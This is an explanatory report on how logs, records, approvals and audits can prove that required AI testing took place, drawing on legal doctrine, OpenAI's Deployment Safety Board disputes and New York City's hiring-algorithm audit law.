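# Logs, Records and Audits as Proof That Required AI Testing Was Done

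## Why a skipped test is hard to prove later

A pre-deployment testing requirement is a rule that someone must test or assess an artificial intelligence (AI) model before releasing it or putting it to use. Governments write such rules into law, and companies adopt them as internal policy. Some tests look for errors in the job the system is meant to do, while others check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. The deadline for testing is the release, so a developer breaks the rule the moment it releases an untested model. Months later, an outsider may be unable to tell whether anyone ran the test, on which version of the model, and with what result.

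In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which directed federal agencies to apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact" AI. These include pre-deployment testing that simulates expected real-world outcomes, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. Agencies had 365 days to document their compliance and must disclose any waivers they grant, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

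In early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills that would apply to private AI developers, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would set up an evaluation regime in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The Trump administration's accord with the leading developers is nonbinding, according to a news report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

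### Completed and continuing breaches

A skipped pre-release test is hard to prove later because the model runs the same way whether or not anyone tested it. Many other safety duties apply every day, so the evidence of a breach lasts as long as the breach does. If a factory runs a machine without a guard, for example, an inspector can visit on any morning and see that the guard is missing.

Lawyers describe this as the difference between a continuing breach and a completed one. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, set out the distinction in Article 14 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A completed breach happens at the time of the act, however long the effects last. For example, a torture victim's pain may go on for years, but the breach ends when the torture stops. A continuing breach lasts for as long as the act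 goes on and violates the obligation. The Commission's examples include the unlawful detention of a foreign official and the unlawful occupation of another state's territory.

A breach of a duty to prevent something can be continuing or occur only once. A state that must prevent air pollution from crossing a border is in breach for as long as the pollution flows. The International Law Commission observed that a state that must prevent the publication of certain information may be in breach only once, since publication can defeat the purpose of the duty. Releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) looks much like publication, because nobody can recall the copies. The comparison is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer could withdraw the model and test it late.

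Before a release, there is usually no breach to catch. In a dispute over the damming of the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia's construction works were only preparatory, since it could still have abandoned them, and that the breach came only when it diverted the river. By the same reasoning, a developer that has scheduled a launch but booked no tests has not yet broken a rule about releases.

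The Commission's articles govern states, not companies, and do not cover questions of evidence and proof. But national courts draw the same distinction for companies, and it can decide a case. The closest parallel to a skipped test is a missing construction permit. Between 1994 and 1999, the utility Commonwealth Edison modified five coal-fired power plants without obtaining permits under the Clean Air Act. The United States and Illinois sued in 2009. In *United States v. Midwest Generation, LLC*, Chief Judge Easterbrook (2013) assumed that the work had needed permits but still ruled for the companies, because the violation was complete when construction began without a permit and the government had five years from then to sue. Easterbrook called the utility's decision a "risky strategy". It worked because nobody challenged it in time, and after five years the company could carry on as if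 it held every permit.

The governments argued that each day of operation without the permit was a new violation. Easterbrook answered that Congress sometimes writes statutes that way but had not done so here, because the section was captioned "Preconstruction requirements" and set conditions for building a plant, not for running one. Two other appeals courts had read it the same way. A third had let a similar case go ahead, but it relied on Tennessee rules that required plants to use the best pollution controls while operating.

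The wording of a testing rule therefore affects how long a skipped test remains a violation. A developer who skips the test would break "Test the model before release" once, as with the construction permit, but would break "Do not offer a model that lacks a valid test" every day the model stayed on sale, as with the Tennessee rules. A daily penalty, such as the $1 million per violation per day in a House draft that Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes, covers more than one day only if the breach continues. In international law too, the duty to stop a wrongful act applies to continuing acts, and a longer breach can call for greater reparation.

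Under the general US time limit on civil penalties, an agency that discovers a violation late does not get more time to sue. In *Gabelli v. SEC*, a 2013 securities fraud case, the Supreme Court held 9–0 that the five-year period begins when the fraud occurs, not when the agency discovers it, according to SCOTUSblog. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Securities and Exchange Commission, unlike a private victim, exists to root out fraud and has legal tools for doing so, including the power to demand trading information, Legal Newsline reports. An AI regulator could face the same deadline without the power to demand test records.

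A legislature might respond by making the record itself compulsory, but a missing record can also be hard to penalize later. US employers must keep logs of workplace injuries for five years. In November 2006 the federal workplace safety agency cited Volks Constructors for failing to do so properly, with fines of $13,300. The agency had six months from a violation to issue a citation, and it argued that failing to make a record was a continuing violation. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *AKM LLC v. Secretary of Labor* (2012), so the citations came too late. The court left open whether a company commits a continuing violation when it keeps exposing workers to unsafe machines.

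### The five facts to prove

A developer has complied with a typical testing rule only if five things are true:

- Someone ran a test.
- The test ran on the version that the developer released. Developers often go on adjusting a model until shortly before launch, and a result for an earlier version may not hold for the final one.
- The test finished before the release.
- The testers used the method that the rule prescribes.
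- The result entered the decision to release. A report that nobody read before the launch meets the other four conditions and protects no one.

The developer needs all five, so an enforcer has to disprove only one. But the evidence for each is in a different place, and nearly all of it is inside the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists what an auditor would want to see. For the version, the auditor would want a cryptographic check that the evaluated and deployed models are the same. For the method, the auditor would want the raw logs of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), with the attacks tried and the model's responses. For the decision, the auditor would compare actual releases with the company's stated thresholds and ask whether any release went ahead despite documented, unresolved safety concerns.

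Outsiders normally have much less evidence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of governance practices, draws its data on pre-deployment testing records from model cards and system cards, the reports that developers publish about their own models. A card can show that the company says it tested, but a reader cannot check from the card alone whether the tested version is the one on sale, or whether anyone with authority over the launch saw the results in time.

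### Why a later test does not settle the matter

An enforcer can test a model after its release, but the result won't show whether the developer ran the required test before a certain date. If the late test finds nothing dangerous, the developer may still have skipped the required test and been lucky. If it finds something alarming, the developer may have tested properly and missed the problem, or found it and released the model anyway, which could break a different rule.

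A late test can still be useful if the developer kept an exact copy of the released version. Investigators with access to that copy can learn roughly what a proper test would have found, and repeating the test may discredit a suspiciously clean report. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing AI by its behaviour, compares the access that governance rules implicitly demand with the access that outside evaluators routinely get under voluntary agreements. It gives its worst grade to cases where nobody provides the necessary access at scale.

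New legal powers could make a skipped test somewhat easier to prove. In September 2026 US senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The power to request proof would be more useful here, because the auditors' tests would show the product's current state rather than whether an earlier test was skipped.

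It is also harder to prove that a test was skipped than to prove that it happened. One reliable, dated record is enough to show that someone ran a test. To show that nobody did, an enforcer has to rule out traces everywhere they might be, including laptops, contractors' files and deleted folders. How much an empty search proves depends on how complete the records are, meaning what share of the tests actually run left a record that a search would find. Suppose that developers skip the test in 20 of every 100 releases, and that only 60 percent of genuine tests leave such a record. A search would then find nothing for the 20 skipped tests and for 32 of the 80 genuine ones, so the chance that an empty search reflects a skipped test is about 38 percent. If 99 percent of genuine tests leave a record, that chance rises to about 96 percent.

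A legislature can avoid much of this difficulty by moving the burden of proof. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, argued that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed. Licensing goes further, since the licensing agency can check its own files for a licence. In the power plant case, nobody had to search for the permits, and the dispute was about whether the utility needed them and whether the suit came too late. NTIA also reports the objection that licensing can favour established companies over new entrants.

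### The kinds of evidence

A contemporaneous record is one that a person with knowledge of an event made at the time or very soon after, such as a tester's dated notes or the minutes of a launch meeting. It is useful as evidence because the writer usually had no lawsuit in mind. But the developer both writes and keeps it, and can lose it or leave out the failures. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024) recommends keeping documentation throughout a system's development and deployment and for some years afterwards, and cites suggestions of three years and of seven. Three years can be too short. If a developer withdraws a model one year after release, a three-year rule lets it destroy the file four years after release, when a five-year limitation period that began at release still has a year to run.

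A log is a time-ordered list of events, usually written by software. Because the software records each run automatically, a log can capture failed tests that a person might leave out. But an administrator can often edit the log or switch it off. A hash chain or similar method makes later edits detectable by tying each entry to the one before.

Third-party attestation is a signed statement by an outside party that a fact is true or that the developer met a requirement. It is more credible than the developer's own word because the outsider has no launch date to meet. But it covers only what the outsider saw, and the developer often chooses and pays the outsider. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) describes AI audits as typically ad hoc, commissioned by the vendor and non-binding, with methods that differ too much for easy comparison. The approach is still spreading. Reuters' *US administration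 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that companies that signed the administration's accord agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026. Monitoring safety in general is less specific than certifying that a particular test was done before a particular release.

Witnesses can describe what nobody wrote down, especially whether the people who approved a launch had seen the results and cared about them. But witnesses forget, and few could say from memory, two years later, which of several near-identical versions they had tested. An employee may also fear losing their job or hold a grudge.

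The remaining option is to infer from the absence of an expected test report that the test was probably not done. The missing report is often the only evidence that points directly to a skipped test, and it takes little effort to gather. It is weak evidence wherever record-keeping is patchy, as the figures above suggest, though courts sometimes strengthen it by presuming against a party that should have kept the record.

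### When skipping pays

A developer that cares only about money will skip a test when the gain from skipping is larger than the penalty it can expect. If G is the gain, p the probability that an enforcer detects and proves the breach, and F the penalty, skipping pays when

G > p × F.

The probability p of a penalty is the chance that an enforcer investigates the release before the limitation period ends, multiplied by the chance that it can then prove its case. In a hypothetical example, a developer would gain $30 million by skipping the tests and launching a month early, and the penalty is $150 million, so skipping is profitable on average only if p is below 20 percent. Suppose the enforcer has a 40 percent chance of investigating in time and, without records, can prove a skipped test in one investigation out of ten. Then p is 4 percent and the expected penalty is $6 million, which leaves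 the developer with an expected net gain of $24 million.

Suppose the developer must also deposit a dated test record, naming the exact version, with an outside body before release. Even if the regulator is no more likely to investigate than before, it now proves its case eight times out of ten, because a missing deposit is easy to show. That raises p to 32 percent and the expected penalty to $48 million, so skipping the test loses $18 million. Without the records, the legislature would have to raise the penalty above $750 million to make skipping a loss. Deposits also make it easier to check for skipped tests, since a clerk could compare a list of releases with a list of deposits, so the 40 percent chance of investigation would rise as well.

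The condition is crude because it leaves out lost customers, criminal charges and staff scruples, all of which make skipping the test less attractive. It also assumes that the records are honest. If developers that skip the test can forge a deposit well enough that the regulator proves only four cases in ten, p falls back to 16 percent and the expected penalty drops to $24 million. Skipping the test is then profitable again, because the gain is $30 million.

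## Missing approvals at OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI adopted a release rule before any law required one. It and Microsoft, its main investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, and either company needed the board's approval to deploy a model above a certain capability threshold. OpenAI (2023) described the arrangement in a statement for that year's AI safety summit in Britain. The board had no say over whether to train a model, only whether to deploy it. It strongly emphasized adversarial testing, or red teaming. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model to qualify for review.

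A rule like this should be easier to check than a duty to test, because an approval is a formal decision by a known body and should produce a document. But in its statement, OpenAI did not give the threshold or say whether a limited trial with real users counted as a deployment.

The safety board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the whole company on behalf of a nonprofit. The directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days. Much of what outsiders know about the safety board comes from people involved in that conflict.

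### The GPT-4 test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine, with a built-in chatbot, on users in India. One of them left the first public trace of the test on November 23, 2022, by complaining on Microsoft's support site about "rude" responses from a chatbot called "Sidney". Outsiders noticed the post only in February 2023, when Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic shared it, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago*. By then Microsoft had released the new Bing to a limited set of users, and the chatbot had told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, as Fortune (2023) recounted.

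The complaint proved that a chatbot was live on a certain day, but the user could not have known which model was running it. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. The statement did not show whether the tests later used GPT-4.

The New Yorker reported in 2026 that OpenAI's directors heard about the test from an employee, who took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. According to passages from the article quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter was "completely ignored".

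The public learned of the missing approval in June 2024 from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division. He told the New York Times, in an article that the NZ Herald republished, that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He also said that the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and that it then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

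Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied it, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft rejected it. Microsoft then reversed course, more than 18 months after the user's complaint. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan pointed out the reversal in a letter to Altman and credited it to the former employee's disclosure.

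Shaw disputed the model version, which is one of the five facts an enforcer has to prove. Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, so he could not refute Shaw's denial with a document. A log of which model answered Indian users on a given day would have shown whether Shaw was right. Shaw may have made an honest mistake, but that would mean Microsoft's spokesman could not reliably find out what the company had released a year and a half earlier.

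Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do anything a human can), testified about the episode in May 2026. She said the model itself did not pose a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She was concerned about the precedent and wanted safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably". Her view of the risk also helps explain the long delay, because few people outside the company have any reason to look for a skipped review that does no serious harm.

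### The GPT-4 features

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documentation and learned that the safety board had approved only one. The journalist Keach Hagey reported the episode in 2025, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes her account.

Toner had been told of three approvals, so she could expect three documents. She could check for them without understanding the features or testing anything. The request worked because the safety board handled few releases and gave its approvals formally, so nearly every genuine approval would have left a document.

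Toner had her answer before the directors fired Altman, so it took her a year at most. The public did not hear her explanation of the firing until she gave an interview in May 2024, and the details about the three features followed a year later in Hagey's account. In the 2024 interview, Toner also said that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. This shows a serious limit of document requests, because a director cannot ask for the approval of a release that she has not heard of.

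OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, replied that the company was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He said an independent review had found that the directors did not fire Altman over product safety or security, Silicon UK reported. Taylor's answer was about the firing and does not settle whether the safety board had approved the features. The review is also hard to check because OpenAI never released a report of it, and people who spoke to the New Yorker disagreed about whether all the directors who joined later had received even the oral briefings.

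Even when a record exists, it may be disputed. The New Yorker also reported on an earlier vote about OpenAI's corporate structure, in passages that thezvi quotes. Notes made at the time recorded the director Holden Karnofsky voting against the new structure, but the company's official minutes recorded an abstention. OpenAI gave the magazine the minutes and said that several employees remembered him abstaining.

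### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the safety board. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the department, and he gave a different answer.

Murati's account became public as sworn evidence in May 2026, about two and a half years after the model's release. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, and the jury watched a recording of her deposition. A lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, and she said no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She testified that what Kwon and Altman were saying "were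 not the same thing", and called this a "misalignment" between the two men (*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*).

Of the three disputes over approval, an insider caught this one fastest, because Murati checked Altman's claim while OpenAI was still preparing the release. She could check it because he had attributed the decision to a particular department and she was senior enough to ask its head.

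Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the courtroom. Murati's reported testimony supports part of this, that Altman misstated the legal department's view, but it does not settle whether the safety board eventually reviewed the model. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had included the episode in a 52-page memo to the independent directors in 2023. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in October 2025, he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He had relied on what Murati told him and had never asked Kwon. Sutskever said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters. He had sent the memo as a disappearing message for fear of a leak, but a copy survived and became an exhibit.

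Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as a paid expert on nonprofit governance. According to The Mendocino Voice, Schizer was asked to assume that Molo's version was true, and he said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His testimony is an opinion on how serious a skipped review would be and is not evidence of whether OpenAI skipped one.

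OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor to Musk's AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Its lawyers also got Campbell to agree that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. These are reasons to be careful with the plaintiff's claims, but a dated approval for GPT-4 Turbo would have more directly answered the claim that nobody reviewed it.

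This dispute differs from the one over the GPT-4 features because Altman said no approval was necessary. If he had been right, there would have been no approval document and no breach, so a missing document would not have proved a breach. A company can remove this ambiguity by requiring a written exemption for any release that doesn't need approval, signed by someone with the authority to grant it. A release with neither an approval nor an exemption on file is then a breach. The federal rule that agencies must disclose their waivers of minimum AI practices serves a similar purpose.

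### The rushed tests of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that works with text, speech and images, in May 2024. Two months later, people familiar with the launch told reporters that the safety team had about a week for its tests. OpenAI had sent launch party invitations before testing began, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. A company spokesman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said OpenAI had not cut corners.

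Both sides agreed that the tests took place, and OpenAI published a system card describing them in August 2024, about three months after the launch. The complaint was that the tests were too hasty to be reliable, so a request like Toner's would have produced plenty of documents without resolving it. To judge reliability, an outsider would need the test plan, the raw results and an agreed standard for how much testing is enough. OpenAI's critics could not point to a rule that set a minimum number of days for testing.

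The party invitations are useful evidence of whether the test results could affect the decision to release. If the invitations went out before the tests were run, OpenAI had chosen a launch date before it knew what the tests would find. This does not prove that OpenAI ignored the results, since it could still have postponed the launch. The Decoder saw two possible explanations for the haste. Either OpenAI was acting recklessly for commercial gain, or its managers thought that the safety concerns about current AI were exaggerated. Test logs could not show which explanation is right, but people who attended the launch meetings might know.

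### Who can ask for the document

Toner and Murati got answers quickly because of their positions. As a director, Toner was entitled to ask for the safety board's paperwork, and Murati could ask the head of the legal department directly. Kokotajlo had left the company and had no document to show. Warren and Trahan could write to Altman, but a letter does not oblige anyone to produce records. The court could compel testimony, but it heard about the safety board only because Musk had sued over something else, and by then the events were two to four years old.

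Without that right, outsiders depend on insiders who are willing to talk. Such insiders can be valuable. In the India case, Microsoft's confirmation came only after Kokotajlo spoke. But the case also shows how easily a company can dismiss a witness whose information is secondhand. Insiders may also have reasons to keep quiet. According to the whistleblowers Platformer covered, OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign restrictive nondisparagement agreements. Other insiders have interests that a court must weigh. Murati, for example, was running her own AI company by the time the jury heard her. Nobody can say how many other approvals were missing, because leaks reveal only the cases that somebody noticed and chose to talk about.

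Directors may not get reliable information either. According to TechCrunch, McCauley testified that the directors' main way of overseeing the company was "being called into question" because they could not trust what management told them. OpenAI has since changed its structure. OpenAI (2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group, which assesses risks and advises the company's leaders, and a Safety and Security Committee of the board of directors, formed in May 2024, which oversees major releases. The committee involves directors more closely in release decisions, but everyone involved still works for or governs OpenAI.

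A law could give a regulator the same right to request approval documents that Toner had. For a publicly announced release like GPT-4 Turbo, the regulator could request the approval the next day and might discover within weeks that it was missing. For the test in India, the regulator would also have needed a rule such as a duty to report every deployment to real users, including small trials, because for months hardly anyone outside the two companies knew there was an approval to request.

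## New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

New York City has required bias tests for some hiring software since July 2023, and university researchers and state auditors have tried to check whether employers comply. They had less information than OpenAI's directors, who knew which release they were asking about. Recruiters use the software out of public view, so an outsider often cannot tell whether an employer uses it.

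New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results and notified candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate such audits for commercial algorithmic systems.

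The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer must stop using a tool once its latest audit is more than a year old. The duty applies to every day of use, so a breach continues until the employer gets an audit or drops the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year for a single violation. The rule's wording avoids the time limit that defeated the government in the power plant case, but DCWP still has to prove that the employer was using a tool the law covers.

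The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates, but only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the rule, that happens in three situations:

- The employer relies on the software's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

The law does not cover a recruiter who gives the score the same weight as an interview. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can therefore use identical software when only one of them needs an audit. People outside the recruitment office cannot see how much weight a score carried.

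### The impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate by dividing the number of people selected from that group by the number in the group who applied. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

In an example from the city's rule, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 percent). White applicants have the highest rate of any group, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is

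43.6 ÷ 51.7 = 0.84.

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor does this for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two.

US regulators and courts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. In a small group, selecting one more person can move the ratio above 0.8. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

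Local Law 144 sets no passing mark for audits. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's guidance for employers, explains that an employer may keep using a tool after a poor result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The published summary can establish some of the facts an enforcer needs. It gives the date of the latest audit and the date the employer began using the tool, so in the first year a reader can see which came first. In later years the summary shows only the newest audit, so a reader can no longer tell whether the employer had one when it started. Because the rule does not require a version number, a vendor could change the software after the audit without the reader knowing. An employer may also take the summary down six months after it last uses the tool.

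*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on access and evidence in AI auditing, uses the law as a case study and notes that auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. DCWP does not approve auditors. It only bars those who helped make, sell or use the tool, or who work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

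### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as job seekers might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching the employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for other parts of the job market.

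Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice, including 11 that had posted both. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, the researchers found 14 audits and 12 notices.

Other searches also found few audits. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported public results from five companies about two months after enforcement began. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They had found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies.

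Wright and colleagues reject the conclusion that about 95 percent of the employers in the Cornell sample broke the law, because there are at least seven reasons an employer may have posted nothing. The table lists these reasons, with an assessment of each under the city's rule.

| Why the search found nothing | Did the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
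| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but chose not to post it | Yes |
| It notified candidates by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents where the searchers missed them | Only if they were not clear and conspicuous |

The researchers call this situation "null compliance". An observer who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or the law did not apply. For the same reason, no one can calculate the share of employers that comply. If 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, the 18 posted audits would suggest 90 percent compliance, but if 200 did, the figure would be 9 percent. Both percentages assume that every employer that posted an audit had to, but one included a long disclaimer arguing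 that its tool was not covered.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some or all may have been right, but the researchers had no power to check. Two others supplied audits that the search had missed. The last said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that other employers backed away from the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. The law may therefore have changed behaviour in ways that a count of audits misses. But when an employer's website shows no audit, outsiders cannot tell from the site whether the employer has stopped using the tool or is hiding an audit.

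### The incentive to hide a bad result

The audits that employers published showed good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but Wright and colleagues think it more likely that employers withheld bad results or that some measurements were wrong. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several audit providers also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

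The researchers knew of one employer that had taken its audit down before their search began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not reply to their inquiry, and the researchers noted that the employer might simply have stopped using the tool in the city.

An employer has a financial reason to hide a poor audit, since publishing it gives plaintiffs and other regulators evidence of discrimination. A lawyer might reasonably advise that a city fine is the smaller risk, especially if the city is unlikely to notice.

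The legal risk of publishing an audit has since changed. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that harm a group without intent to discriminate. But in December 2025 New York State wrote disparate-impact claims expressly into its human rights law, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains. A poor audit could still help a plaintiff in New York.

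### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the city's enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Nobody has fully investigated the 17, so some may not be breaches. The Comptroller's staff attributed the difference to poor procedure, since DCWP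 had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The review could not show how many employers had skipped the audit altogether. DCWP took its 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Employers that had never commissioned an audit, or had not published theirs, were not on the lists, so publishing an audit made a company more likely to be reviewed.

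DCWP relied mainly on complaints to monitor employers that had published no audit, but the complaint system worked badly. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaint line, 75 percent never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP received very few real complaints and had not tried to find out why.

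Better call handling would solve only part of the problem. In its guidance, DCWP asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type and explain the suspected violation. But a candidate who never received a notice is unlikely to know that a tool was involved, let alone its name. Candidates also cannot sue under Local Law 144, so they cannot use such a suit to get the employer's records.

### The city's response

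DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had made it rely mainly on complaints. But DCWP had barely looked at employers that published nothing, so it would have had little evidence of widespread breaches even if they existed.

DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor the annual audit deadlines, and use interviews, system documents and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller's staff had found. This account comes from Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, advises employers on these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. DLA Piper also reports that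 DCWP accepted most of the recommendations.

It is unclear how far DCWP could have enforced the law without complaints. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely used it.

DCWP was short of money at the start of 2026. In March it faced a funding cut from $81.7 million to $74.7 million under the mayor's preliminary budget, and a deputy commissioner testified that the agency took six months to open an investigation after a complaint, according to Streetsblog's *Mamdani’s Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch* (2026).

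By autumn the prospects for enforcement had improved. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a more aggressive agency under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor had announced plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and in September Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can also issue subpoenas.

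The new staff should help DCWP spot defective audits, and subpoenas could help it learn which employers use the tools. But employers still decide first whether the law covers them. In August 2026, DCWP's public page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed no newer rule and still carried an announcement that enforcement would begin in July 2023.

In October DCWP proposed that companies keep logs of every covered customer-service chatbot conversation for three years, along with the disclosures they made to customers. The hiring rule does not require comparable records of how recruiters used a tool's scores.

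### Finding out who is bound

If an enforcer knows that an employer must publish an audit, a missing audit is strong evidence of a breach and takes minutes to find. Otherwise, a missing audit proves very little, so a publication duty works best alongside some way to identify who has to publish.

Wright and colleagues suggest first narrowing the employer's discretion by covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. An enforcer would then have to prove only that the employer used the software on candidates, and a contract or invoice could be strong evidence of that. However, employers would have to pay for audits of scores that their recruiters barely look at.

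They also suggest that employers file audits in a common repository. Outsiders would not have to search company websites, and audits would remain available after employers took them down. A clerk could also notice when a company that filed last year had not filed this year, but the repository would not reveal employers that had never filed.

A register of users would address that gap by requiring every employer that uses automated hiring software to declare it, whether or not the software needs an audit. But employers would be reporting on themselves. New York already relies on its own agencies to report the AI tools they use (City & State, 2026), and private employers with something to hide may disclose less. The city could check the register against vendors' customer lists, but it has little authority over vendors based elsewhere. A register matters less for audits of frontier developers,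 the few companies that train the models that need the most computation.

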